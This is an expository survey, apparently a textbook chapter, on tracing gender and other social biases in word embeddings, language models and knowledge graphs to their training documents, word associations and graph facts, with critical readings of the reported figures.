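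One possible approach is to choose the linking contexts in advance. Louis-Alexandre and Waldner (2023), in *Visual Exploration of Indirect Bias in Language Models*, did this for BERT, a contextual model, using 779 common US first names as the link. To score the indirect association between "hairdresser" and "woman", for example, they measured how much more probable BERT makes each name in a sentence about a hairdresser than in the same sentence with the job hidden. They measured in the same way how strongly each name predicts "woman". The indirect score is the correlation between the two measures across all the names, so it is high when the names BERT associates with hairdressers are also the ones it associates with women.

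They compared the indirect score with a direct score, which puts both words in a single sentence. A Norwegian health survey had covered beer, wine, liquor and alcohol in general, and wine was the only one that women drank relatively more of. The indirect score matched this pattern, but the direct score linked all four to women. Across 99 occupations, the indirect score tied beer and liquor to jobs such as mechanic and fireman, which it also tied to men, so gender could explain a link between words that don't mention it, such as "beer" and "mechanic". The direct score paired "fireman" with "water" and "farmer" with "milk", probably because the model was responding to what these people work with rather than what they drink.

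Four drinks are very few for a validation, and names don't convey every kind of information. Volunteers who explored the scores found beer most strongly associated with Vietnam and the United States, but they doubted this result. Louis-Alexandre and Waldner suspect that a list of popular American names is a poor link for attributes such as country of origin.

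## Tracing a bias score to documents

Splitting a score by context word shows that "nurse" leans female partly because of words such as "midwife", but an auditor may also want to know which articles are responsible. In 2019, Brunet and colleagues introduced a method that estimates, for every document in a corpus, how much the WEAT effect size would change without it. The method can detect some of the indirect association, which a search for articles that mention nurses and women together would miss.

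### What one document contributes

Let B be the bias score, w the vectors trained on the whole corpus and w̃ the vectors trained on the corpus without document k. The document's contribution is

Δₖ = B(w) − B(w̃)

If the effect size is 1.140 with an article and 1.138 without it, the article contributes 0.002. A negative contribution means the article lowers the score. The same definition works for a paragraph, for everything one author wrote, or for a single fact in a knowledge graph.

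Measuring contributions directly would mean retraining the vectors once per document, which is 1.4 million times for 20 years of the *New York Times*. Brunet and colleagues estimate them instead:

1. Subtract the document's co-occurrence counts from those of the corpus. This is easy with GloVe, which trains on a table of counts, because the table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents.
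2. List the WEAT words that appear in the document.
3. Estimate a new vector for each of those words and leave all the other vectors alone.
4. Recompute WEAT and subtract the result from the original score.

The third step uses an influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. Training ideally ends where the loss (the sum that GloVe minimises) is lowest, so the slope there is zero. Removing a document changes the loss a little, so the slope at the old vectors is no longer exactly zero. An influence function divides that slope by the curvature of the loss to estimate how far away the new lowest point is. Because the loss depends on many numbers, its curvature is a table of second derivatives, called the Hessian.

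For the whole of GloVe, this table is far too big. The *Times* model has about 86 million adjustable numbers, so its Hessian would have more than 7 quadrillion cells. Brunet and colleagues therefore let only the word vectors change, and hold the context vectors uⱼ and the offsets bᵢ and cⱼ fixed. Each word vector then depends only on its own row of counts, and the Hessian breaks up into one small block per word, 200 by 200 for the *Times* vectors:

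Hᵢ = Σ 2 f(Xᵢⱼ) uⱼ uⱼᵀ, summed over the neighbours j

w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (g̃ᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the slope for word i with the original counts, and g̃ᵢ is the slope after subtracting the document's counts. The blocks don't depend on the document, so a test with 32 words needs only 32 of them for the whole corpus.

A GloVe model with one number per word illustrates the update. In this example, "he" has the context vector +1 and "she" has −1, both have the same offset, and all counts have equal weight. The best value for a word is then half the logarithm of the ratio of its counts. A word that appears 20 times near "he" and 10 times near "she" gets ½ ln(20/10) = 0.35. Removing an article that contains five of the "she" mentions raises this value to ½ ln(20/5) = 0.69. The update formula gives exactly this answer because the loss is a parabola. It is inexact for real GloVe because retraining would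 also move the context vectors and because the weights f change with the counts.

The same approximation also yields what Brunet and colleagues call the bias gradient, the change in the score for a small increase in each co-occurrence count. It has a cell for every pair of words in the vocabulary, but only the rows for the WEAT words can differ from zero. Unlike contributions, which rank documents, the gradient ranks word pairs, including pairs with only one WEAT word. It might show, for example, that the score depends heavily on how often "hers" appears near "telescope". Multiplying each cell by a document's count for that pair and summing the results gives a second estimate of the document's contribution. Because GloVe takes the logarithm of each count, the gradient is undefined for pairs that never co-occur and can't predict the effect of new text that brings two words together for the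 first time.

### Testing the predictions by retraining

Brunet and colleagues tried the method on two corpora and two of the original WEAT tests. One compares science and arts words by gender, and the other compares musical instruments and weapons by pleasantness, a bias few people would object to.

| | Simple English Wikipedia | *New York Times*, 1987–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| documents | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
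| words of text | 17 million | 976 million |
| numbers per vector | 75 | 200 |
| effect size, science and arts | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| effect size, instruments and weapons | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| r², science and arts | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| r², instruments and weapons | 0.993 | 0.997 |

The r² values compare the predicted effect sizes with those after retraining. Removing a single article changes the score by less than the random variation between training runs, so the team removed articles in sets. For each corpus and test, it chose the articles predicted to raise or lower the score most, in sets of 10 to 1,000 for Wikipedia and 100 to 10,000 for the *Times*. It then trained five new embeddings without each set. The score changed significantly for 38 of these 40 sets. It also changed significantly for 2 of 36 randomly chosen sets, about what chance would produce.

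The r² values are higher than they would be for ordinary documents. Each was calculated from ten sets taken from the two extremes of the ranking, where the true changes were far apart, so a method that got only their direction and rough size right would also score highly. r² can also be high when the predicted changes are the wrong size. When removing a set reversed the bias, the method underestimated the change, although it still ranked the sets correctly. There is no direct check of the prediction for a single article in the middle of the ranking.

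The team also trained word2vec on the *Times* without the 10,000 articles (about 0.7% of the corpus) that contributed most to the science and arts bias in GloVe. Word2vec's effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on analogies. In the GloVe vectors, the science and arts words also moved along a gender direction like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used, so the change wasn't specific to the WEAT formula.

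A simpler way to rank documents is to compute WEAT on the rows of a PPMI table and see how much it changes when each document's counts are gone. On the *Times*, WEAT scores from PPMI rows and from GloVe were clearly related over 2,000 random word sets (r² = 0.725). But PPMI was much worse at finding the documents that mattered to GloVe. These are the changes in the science and arts effect on Wikipedia after retraining GloVe without the documents that each method chose:

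| documents removed | chosen by PPMI | chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10, to reduce the bias | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |
| 10, to increase the bias | −0.5% | +32% |
| 300 | +47% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the bias reversed. WEAT on PPMI rows compares whole rows, so it includes shared contexts as well as direct association, and the table therefore doesn't compare direct with indirect association. The PPMI ranking doesn't account for how GloVe weights and compresses the counts. The comparison also favours the influence method, because that method approximates GloVe.

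### Influential articles without the test words

Brunet and colleagues read the 50 *Times* articles with the largest predicted effects on the science and arts score. Most of the effects made sense. An obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand raised the bias more than any other article, and a report on 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men, also raised it. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" had the second largest effect in lowering it. Other effects were puzzling, such as that of a Long Island events guide, which raised the bias even though it announced an astronomy evening run by a group for women in science.

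Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms of them and some of the male and female terms. An auditor who searched for articles with one of the test's science words near "she" or "he" would have missed them.

Such an article affects the score through the gendered words. Suppose it uses "hers" near "telescope". Training moves the vector for "hers" towards the context vector for "telescope". Other articles use "astronomy" near "telescope", so "hers" and "astronomy" end up closer together. This is second-order association at the level of a single document. A similar effect might explain why three of the ten articles that lowered the bias most were about estrogen or hormone therapy, since reports on medical trials could easily use words for women near research terms.

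The finding is stronger evidence against counting with a fixed word list than against counting in general. Brunet and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 articles lacked the science and arts words, and a search that included synonyms might have found some of them. The method also can't detect every indirect effect. It assigns a contribution of exactly zero to any document with none of the 32 test words, because it changes only the vectors of test words that appear in the document. An article that linked "telescope" with "observatory" and didn't mention anyone's gender could still affect the real score by moving the context vectors.

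### Rare test words dominate

Many of the 50 articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers". In the *Times*, "astronomy" is the rarest of the eight science words and "hers" is the rarest of the eight female words. Across the test words, the logarithm of a word's frequency strongly predicted how far the word moved relative to the others when the chosen articles were removed (r² = 0.828).

In the one-number GloVe, removing a few mentions moves a rare word more than a common one. Removing five moved a word with 20 and 10 mentions from 0.35 to 0.69, but would move a word with 2,000 and 1,000 mentions only from 0.347 to 0.349. WEAT weights "hers" and "her" equally, so a large move by the rarer word can shift the score.

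This helps explain how removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the *Times* corpus, could reverse the effect. Their removal worked partly by shifting a few rare words that happen to be on the test list, so the reversal doesn't show that these articles were the source of the newspaper's bias. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could also exploit this weakness by adding or deleting a few well-chosen documents to get a better score. Before drawing conclusions from a list of influential articles, it makes sense to repeat the trace without the rarest test words and see which articles remain on the list.

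### Using the influential text to reduce bias

Deleting the influential articles also removes their other content. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) reweights them instead. The method multiplies each document's co-occurrence counts by the document's estimated contribution to the bias and subtracts the result from the corpus table. This reduces the weight of articles that raise the bias and increases the weight of those that lower it. The same influence formula then updates the test words' vectors. On Simple English Wikipedia, the science and arts effect fell from 0.577 to 0.461 and the instruments and weapons effect from 1.04 to 0.964, while analogy accuracy stayed at about 35%.

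These changes are small, and McGovern reports no significance test. In Brunet and colleagues' experiments on the same corpus, the standard deviation between training runs was 0.150 for the first test and 0.213 for the second, larger than either improvement, though McGovern averaged over ten trials. McGovern's starting scores also differ from the earlier 0.957 and 0.108, with no explanation. The only listed setting that differs is the minimum number of times a word must occur to be included, which is 20 instead of 15, and the vocabulary size is the same in both. Because the method changes only the vectors of the test words, a science word that isn't on the list, such as "biology", keeps any bias it had.

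Brunet's formulas need a table of counts, so they don't apply directly to skip-gram. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, derived a version that works for any model trained by gradient descent, even when the training task differs from the quantity of interest:

influence of sentence z = −∇WEAT · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The right-hand part, where L is skip-gram's training loss, estimates how giving the sentence more weight would shift the model's parameters. The left-hand part is how the WEAT score responds to such a shift. Silva and colleagues used about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, each containing a sentence that editors had judged slanted and its neutral rewrite. Vectors trained on the neutral rewrites were not consistently less biased. For example, their effect size linking men with mathematics was 0.66, compared with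 0.52 for vectors trained on the slanted sentences.

Two of the most influential sentences for the racial bias score in the neutral set were definitions, one of Jewish self-hatred and one of Islamophobia. Neither contained any of the test's names or pleasant words. They linked religion with unpleasant words, and in these vectors African American names had an average cosine of 0.12 with religious terms, against 0.06 for European American names. The names were therefore probably linked to unpleasantness through religion. As with the *Times* articles, only one side of the test appeared in the text. Silva and colleagues noticed the link only after reading the sentences and then building a second test for religion. They list as a limitation that the method returns seemingly unrelated text for second-order links.

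The team also trained the model further, away from the sentences that raised the bias and towards those that lowered it. On the slanted sentences, the racial effect fell from 0.53 to 0.02, and swapping the two sets made the bias worse. These results confirm that the method found text that affects WEAT, but they are weak evidence of less bias because the team chose the sentences with the same score it used to judge the result. Some of the sentences that lowered the score had little to do with fairness. One, about a male violinist joining a group of bluegrass musicians, lowered the career score by associating men more closely with music.

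### Tracing bias in language models

GloVe is an easy case for influence functions because, with the context vectors fixed, the loss for each word is smooth and convex, with a single minimum. A language model's loss is not convex, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The true effect of leaving out one example also varies a great deal between training runs (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). A language model's Hessian is too large to invert, so every method for these models relies on an approximation of it.

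In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to Brunet's on large language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict occupations from 10,000 short biographies, plus 150 gender-biased ones they had planted. They then collected biased answers from the models and ranked the training examples by the similarity of their gradients to those of the answers, a shortcut that leaves out the Hessian. The 100 highest-ranked examples included 61 planted ones for Llama and 67 for Gemma. Ranking with a general-purpose text embedding found 50.

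The team measured the bias by comparing how often each model recognised male and female physicians as physicians. The table shows the gap between the two rates.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| without the planted examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| with all of them | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| after removing the top 100 by gradient | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| after removing the top 100 by text embedding | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The method worked for Gemma and hardly at all for Llama. One reason may be that 89 of the planted examples were still in Llama's training data. But using the text embedding to remove 50 planted examples made Llama's gap much larger, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. Pan and colleagues, who give no uncertainty intervals, suggest instead that the text embedding also removed useful examples. Planted examples are probably easier to find than ordinary ones, because they all come from one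 source.

Results on the related problem of toxic text are also mixed. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) ranked training examples with standard influence functions, removed the top ones and retrained Pythia-160M, a small language model, but this did not effectively reduce toxicity. In the benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025), attribution methods did substantially worse at finding unsafe examples when the training set also contained safe examples that resembled them. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies have found that influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to what happens after filtering or reweighting the data. An influence ranking for such a model therefore identifies only candidate documents, and confirming their effect requires retraining.

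Brunet's finding about articles without the test words has a recent parallel in grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia and ranked the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical skills. For 14 of the skills, fewer than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the relevant construction; for the other, 34% did. Retraining without the 60,000 most influential sentences that lacked the construction reduced accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing similar random sentences did. The reduction was larger for every skill in all five models. Direct examples still had some relevance, since they were more common near the top of the ranking than in the corpus as a whole.

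Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on grammar and facts by training models with and without the text that carried a given property. They too found that the influential examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property. They caution that an example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the query. To reduce this problem, they also subtract an example's influence on a wrong sentence from its influence on a right one that differs only in the property being tested. For gender bias, the natural pair would be the same sentence with "she" and with "he".

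Most recent work on social bias in training data compares totals instead of tracing documents. *How far can bias go?* found that the proportions of women and men across occupations in Dolma correlate strongly with those in text written by the OLMo-7B base model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those of the models, across eight policy issues. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to tracing documents by using patterns in the training data to judge whether the foods and clothes that OLMo-7B associated with 110 cultures were memorised. Cultures that appear often in the data yielded more memorised associations, and some rare ones yielded none. None of these results shows how a model would behave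 if particular documents were left out of its training data.

Totals can also fail to explain a model's behaviour. When Gadhia and colleagues asked OLMo 3 for stories about workers of unstated gender, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of fine-tuning as before it. Neither the small surplus of female words in that stage's data nor its mostly male mentions of occupations can explain the increase. After two more stages, the odds were 3.14 times the original, though the intervals for the three stages overlap. Most of the shift came with the first stage, so its data would be the obvious place to try an influence method.

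## Tracing associations through knowledge graphs and word-association networks

Silva and colleagues found that religion connected African American names to unpleasant words, but they had to read influential sentences to notice it. A vector doesn't show intermediate steps like this. The vector for "nurse" may lie close to the one for "she", but its few hundred numbers don't show that "gentle" connects them. A graph stores each connection as a separate link, so an auditor can follow a path from "she" to "nurse" and read every step.

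What a path can establish depends on what the links record:

| type of graph | what a link records | what it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| word-association network | someone answered one word with the other | what people, or models, associate |
| knowledge graph | a fact about an individual, such as (Marie Curie, profession, chemist) | the database, and models trained on it |
| commonsense graph | a general statement, such as (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) | what contributors wrote about a group, and models trained on it |

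None of these graphs records which words appear near each other in a corpus, so a path can suggest, but not prove, why a word's corpus-trained vector is closer to female words than to male ones.

### Spreading gender through word associations

In a free-association test, people see a cue word and write down the first words that come to mind. *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test* (Du, Wu and Lan, 2019) builds a network from Small World of Words, the largest English collection of such tests. The cleaned data contained 3.7 million responses from about 84,000 people and produced a network of 12,217 words and 1.28 million links. The weight of a link is the number of times people answered one of its words with the other.

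Gender then spreads through the network from ten pairs of seed words, such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt":

1. Give every male seed word a male value of 1 and every female seed word a female value of 1. All other values start at 0.
2. Update each word's values by mixing what arrives from its neighbours with its own starting values.
3. Repeat until the values stop changing.
4. Subtract each word's female value from its male value to get its score.

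The update in the second step is

Pₜ₊₁ = αTPₜ + (1 − α)P₀

P holds the values of all the words, P₀ holds their starting values, and α sets how much of each word's value comes from its neighbours. T is the table of link weights, each divided by the square root of the product of the two words' total weights. This stops words with many links from dominating.

Take an invented network of three words, where "she" is linked to "gentle" and "gentle" is linked to "nurse", both with weight 1. The total weights are 1, 2 and 1, so each link has a value of 1/√2 = 0.71 in T. With α = 0.5, the female values change like this:

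| | she | gentle | nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| after one update | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0 |
| after two updates | 0.625 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| final | 0.583 | 0.236 | 0.083 |

"Nurse" gets a female value even though nobody answered "nurse" with "she" or the reverse. Du, Wu and Lan set α to 0.99, which lets gender values spread much further through the network. With that setting, "nurse" in this example would have a value of 0.246, almost as high as the 0.256 for "she".

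They compared the network's scores with cosine scores from word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. The first two rows below are correlations, and the other three are effect sizes for gender on the WEAT scale. An asterisk marks an effect size significant at the 5% level.

| | word2vec | association network |
|---|---|---|
| women's share of US occupations | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped jobs are | 0.57 | 0.66 |
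| career and family | 1.42* | 0.89 |
| mathematics and arts | 1.30* | 0.98 |
| science and arts | 1.37* | 1.55* |

The network did as well as the embedding on labour data and better on the ratings. This makes sense because both the ratings and the associations come from asking people what they think. Doing better on the ratings doesn't make the network a better measure of what a corpus contains.

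Du, Wu and Lan suggest using the word-association network as a benchmark for embeddings. Over 11,311 words, its scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with word2vec's, so the two disagree about many words. The correlation fell to 0.05 after they applied Bolukbasi's debiasing method, which removes the gender direction from neutral words. They conclude that some bias survived, because 0.05 is still statistically significant. But with so many words, even a very weak correlation would be significant, and this one accounts for about 0.25% of the variation.

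### Reading the paths

The paths can explain results that would be puzzling in an embedding. "Building" leaned male in the network because people associate both men and buildings with "tall". Other paths come from accidental similarities in spelling or sound, such as the path from "she" to "projection" through "pronoun" and "pro", or the link between "son" and "some".

Short paths are also very easy to find. No two words in the network are more than three links apart, and the average distance is 2.1, so "she" and "he" must both have short paths to "engineer", whether or not people associate engineers with one gender. A path therefore shows bias only if the connections from one gender are stronger than those from the other. The spreading score measures this difference.

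Turning an embedding into a graph doesn't solve the problem of hidden steps. Du, Wu and Lan linked each word to its 105 nearest neighbours in word2vec and ran the same algorithm. The scores correlated at −0.08 with the labour data and 0.03 with the ratings, although cosines from the same vectors had reached almost 0.6. Linking the most similar pairs in the whole vocabulary worked no better. Most of the gendered seed words are among the 2% of words with the most links in the association network, but none rank that high in the graphs made from vectors, so gender has fewer paths to spread along. An auditor who draws a nearest-neighbour graph to explain a biased cosine may find that the graph doesn't show the bias.

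### Men's, women's and models' associations

Petreski and Hashim (2022), in *Word embeddings are biased. But whose bias are they reflecting?*, split the same word-association responses by participants' gender. For each of 37,645 people aged 24 to 47, they calculated the average cosine distance between cues and answers in the Google News vectors. The distance was slightly smaller for men (0.2588) than for women (0.2620), and they conclude that the embedding reflects a male-centred view of the world.

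The difference is statistically clear but tiny, at about 6% of the standard deviation between people. If we picked one man and one woman at random, the man's answers would be closer to the cues about 52% of the time. Petreski and Hashim note that they didn't control for education or native language. Men might also give more predictable answers, which would be closer to the cues in any embedding. Repeating the test with vectors trained only on women's writing would help separate the two explanations.

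Researchers can give language models the same association test. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) built one network from human responses and one each from the responses of Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku. They used the models' responses to about 12,000 cue words, each repeated 100 times. To measure an association, they activated a word such as "woman" and let the activation spread through the network. At each step, a word kept half of its activation and passed the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the link weights. They then compared how much activation reached 25 stereotypically female adjectives, such as "nurturing", and 25 stereotypically male ones, such as "forceful".

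All four networks had significant gender stereotypes. The human network had the strongest overall and Mistral's the weakest. Llama3's stereotypes were stronger for the male adjectives, while Mistral's and Haiku's were stronger for the female ones. Some individual words were exceptions. For example, Haiku's network tied "courageous" more closely to "female" than to "male".

In the human network, the paths from "feminine" to "forceful" and from "masculine" to "compassionate" ran through many words related to sex, but in Haiku's network they did not. Paths that went against a stereotype were longer in both networks, and longest in Haiku's. However, longer paths are to be expected in Haiku's network because it is much sparser, with an average of 8 links per word compared with 26 in the human network.

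This method needs no access to a model's vectors, so it can be used on commercial chatbots. But it measures a model's answers after fine-tuning, which can differ from what its training text contains. "Muslim" had relatively negative associations in the human network and more positive ones in all three models' networks, and Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected. The results can also depend on how the activations are normalised. For emotions towards US political parties, one normalisation tied joy and sadness to the same party. The team chose the other because its results fitted a theory of emotion better, which makes those results weaker evidence.

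### Shifting a person's vector in a knowledge graph

Knowledge graphs such as Wikidata and Freebase hold millions of facts about people. Developers train embeddings on them to predict missing facts, such as someone's occupation. In TransE, a common method, the vector for a person plus the vector for "has occupation" should land near the vector for that person's job.

Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, argue that cosine similarity is the wrong measure because the model predicts a person's job from the sum of the person's vector and the vector for the job relation. The person's vector can lie close to "nurse" while the sum lies close to "doctor". Comparing predictions for two individuals doesn't work either. When they did this for Barack and Michelle Obama, "military commander" came out as one of the 20 most female jobs, although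 Wikidata had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones.

Their measure instead moves a person's vector slightly so that the model rates the person as more male and less female, and then records how the score for each job changes. In their version of TransE, the score for a job is a dot product:

score = (person + has occupation) · job

The shift adds a small multiple α of (male − female) to the person's vector, where "male" and "female" are the graph's own entries for gender. The score therefore changes by

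α (male − female) · job

Suppose α is 0.01, "male" is (1, 0), "female" is (−1, 0), "engineer" is (5, 1) and "nurse" is (−4, 2). The score for "engineer" rises by 0.10 and the score for "nurse" falls by 0.08.

For TransE, the formula no longer depends on the person, so averaging over everyone in the graph, as Fisher and colleagues do, doesn't change the result. The remaining term is a projection on a gender direction, much like RIPA for word vectors. The objection to cosines is sound when comparing a person with a job, but the replacement measure closely resembles existing bias scores.

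These are some of the results for Wikidata:

| job | score | men | women |
|---|---|---|---|
| banker | 0.121 male | 6,664 | 280 |
| engineer | 0.103 male | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| priest | 0.089 male | 21,781 | 270 |
| homekeeper | 0.120 female | 1 | 322 |
| nurse | 0.108 female | 212 | 1,896 |

The scores mostly follow the counts, but "banker" has a higher male score than "priest", even though there are 81 male priests for every female priest and only 24 male bankers for every female banker.

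Fisher and colleagues also found a case that they say a count would miss. "Publisher" was more strongly associated with "Jewish" than with "African American", although Wikidata had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. Their footnote says Wikidata had 1,588 people labelled Jewish and 16,280 labelled African American, so publishers were 1.01% of the first group and 0.11% of the second. That is a ratio of 9.1, with a 95% interval from about 4.6 to 18. A count-based audit that corrected for base rates would easily have found this difference.

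"Restaurateur" is a better candidate for an indirect association. It also leaned towards "Jewish", but Wikidata had one Jewish restaurateur and 21 African American ones, so restaurateurs were more common among African Americans even as a rate. With only one Jewish restaurateur, though, the difference in rates could be chance.

Kraft and Usbeck's (2022) survey of 18 papers on bias in knowledge graphs, *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, reports that *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (2021) found Fisher's measure unsuitable for comparing different types of embedding. An auditor can use the measure to rank jobs within one model, but not to decide which of two models is more biased.

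### Which facts produce the bias

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, traced gender bias to individual facts in Freebase. They measured a job's bias by comparing how well TransE predicts the job for the women and men who hold it. The score is the average prediction error for women minus the average for men, so a positive score means TransE predicts the job more accurately for men.

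| job | score (× 100) | men | women |
|---|---|---|---|
| soldier | 8.65 | 3,110 | 78 |
| engineer | 6.26 | 3,761 | 113 |
| singer | 1.46 | 17,260 | 13,155 |
| animator | −1.70 | 1,342 | 235 |
| nurse | −9.77 | 36 | 466 |

The score for "animator" leans female, even though almost six men are recorded in the job for every woman. A likely reason is that the score compares different people. If the women recorded as animators happen to have other facts that make the job easy to guess, such as links to a studio, the prediction errors for them will be smaller.

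Du, Zheng and colleagues also estimated how a prediction about one person would change if only that person's gender changed. Their single-person score resembles Fisher's measure, but it also divides by the number of facts about the person, because a single fact matters less for someone with hundreds of them. The group score correlated at 0.67 with the gender make-up of US occupations in 2018. The single-person score and Fisher's measure correlated at 0.61 and 0.59 when the team averaged them separately for men and women and then added the two averages.

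To find which facts most affected a group score, the team used an influence function to estimate how the score would change without each triple. For "singer", statements of someone's profession made up about three quarters of the most influential 1% of triples in each direction. Facts about a person mostly pulled a job towards that person's gender. The bias in this graph therefore seems to be mostly direct, unlike some of what Brunet and colleagues found in the *New York Times*. But the approximation gives zero influence to any fact more than two links away from the job, so it couldn't have detected longer chains.

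Retraining without the 500 to 5,000 most influential triples confirmed the ranking. For every occupation tested, the predicted and actual changes correlated at more than 0.95. The predicted sizes of the changes were less reliable, and for "mathematician" they were several times too large. Removing the same number of random triples hardly changed the scores.

The team also tried adding facts. If a job had more men than women, they invented enough women to close half the gap, gave each only a gender and the job, and retrained.

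| job | score before (× 100) | score after (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| architect | 7.30 | 4.32 |
| physicist | 2.16 | 0.22 |
| actor | −7.67 | −6.53 |
| nurse | −9.80 | −9.16 |

For jobs that leaned female, they presumably added men. The bias for "physicist" fell by 90%, but for "nurse" it fell by only 7%. This shows again that the bias depends on more than the number of men and women, though closing the whole gap would have made the test clearer. The invented people also had no birthplace, school or employer, so their vectors probably differed from those of real people.

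Newer systems combine a graph with text. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, compared three graph-only embeddings with SimKGC, which also reads descriptions of each person using BERT. SimKGC had larger gender gaps in its occupation predictions. For example, its gap in recall (the share of people in a job whom the model correctly assigns to it) was 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for the graph-only models. But the gap favoured women, and the graph-only models were so inaccurate (about 4% precision) that they had little room for a gap. The test also included only 149 facts about women's occupations, one of them about a footballer and none about a screenwriter.

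### Stereotypes stored as common sense

Wikidata might record that a particular lawyer was convicted of fraud, while a commonsense graph can contain the claim that lawyers are dishonest. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined two such resources: ConceptNet, a graph that grew out of statements by volunteers on the web, and GenericsKB, a collection of general sentences, mostly from web pages.

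In "Lawyers are Dishonest? Quantifying Representational Harms in Commonsense Knowledge Resources", Mehrabi et al. (2021) gathered statements about 329 groups, defined by origin, gender, religion or profession, and turned ConceptNet's triples into sentences. They hid the name of the group, then ran one classifier for sentiment and another for regard, meaning how favourably a sentence presents the group. They counted any positive or negative statement as an overgeneralisation.

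| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| statements | over 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| overgeneralised, by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| overgeneralised, by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| sentiment classifier agrees with people | 83.1% | 70.3% |
| regard classifier agrees with people | 75.4% | 60.9% |

These percentages are rough. When the regard classifier labelled a statement as prejudiced, human judges agreed only about a third of the time in either resource. A positive or negative statement also isn't necessarily a stereotype. For example, "Nurses care for patients" is favourable, but caring for patients is part of what "nurse" means.

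Coverage was also uneven, with thousands of statements about some groups and none about others. One hostile contributor can write most of the statements about a group that has only a handful.

Such statements can reach word vectors directly. ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word vectors, starts from embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe and moves words closer together if ConceptNet links them. The triple linking "lawyer" to "dishonest" would therefore pull their vectors together even if the two words never appeared near each other, or in similar contexts, in any corpus. Counting co-occurrences or tracing documents could not explain the result. Numberbatch's developers have adjusted it since 2017 to reduce gender and ethnic bias, and Mehrabi and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found it less biased than other embeddings. An auditor still needs to check whether an embedding was trained on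 anything besides text.

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested COMeT, a language model fine-tuned on ConceptNet to generate new triples, which produced claims such as (muslim, Causes, terrorism). They then retrained it without the triples that either classifier had labelled positive or negative. The share of generated triples that human judges rated neutral rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, but the share they considered valid fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. By the classifiers' measures, the neutral share rose by less than one percentage point. Most of the polarised output therefore didn't depend on the triples that the filter caught. It may have come from the text used to pretrain GPT, the underlying model, or from statements the classifiers missed.

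### Missing people and unproven paths

A graph also reflects the choices of its editors. Kraft and Usbeck cite an estimate that 70% of the people in Wikidata are men and 20% are women, with no gender recorded for most of the rest. "Researcher" is the most common occupation recorded, although only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. Automatic extraction adds errors. One widely used program for finding names in text made more mistakes with women's names, so a graph built with it would probably miss more facts about women.

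Correcting these gaps wouldn't make every prediction fair. A graph that lists only male US presidents is accurate, but a model that infers from it that a woman can't be president is wrong. Adding real women from elsewhere in a graph has mixed results. In one experiment that Kraft and Usbeck describe, balancing the common occupations made a model predict more women, but its predictions were further from the proportions in the data.

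An auditor can test a path through a knowledge graph by deleting the relevant triples and retraining, as Du, Zheng and colleagues did with their most influential ones. A path through an association network needs a different test, because the embedding under audit was not trained on the network. Suppose "building" leans male in a set of word vectors, and a path through the network points to "tall" as the reason. The auditor can change the corpus so that "tall" describes women as often as men, then retrain the vectors. If "building" still leans male just as strongly, "tall" was not the reason.

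## Rebalancing the corpus and retraining as a test

Changing the corpus and retraining, as with "tall" and "building", is the strongest check on any explanation of a bias score, whether the explanation came from context words, influential articles or a path through a graph. The steps are:

1. Edit the corpus to remove the suspected cause. For "tall", swap the gendered words in a random half of the sentences where it describes a person.
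2. Count again to confirm that the edit worked.
3. Make a control corpus by swapping gendered words in the same number of random sentences without "tall".
4. Train several embeddings on each of the three corpora, with the same settings.
5. Score direct and indirect bias separately.

In work on debiasing, "direct bias" means that a neutral word lies closer to one gender's words than to the other's. The cosine similarity used to measure it still reflects shared contexts. "Indirect bias" is a link between neutral words that share a stereotype, such as "handsome" and "engineer".

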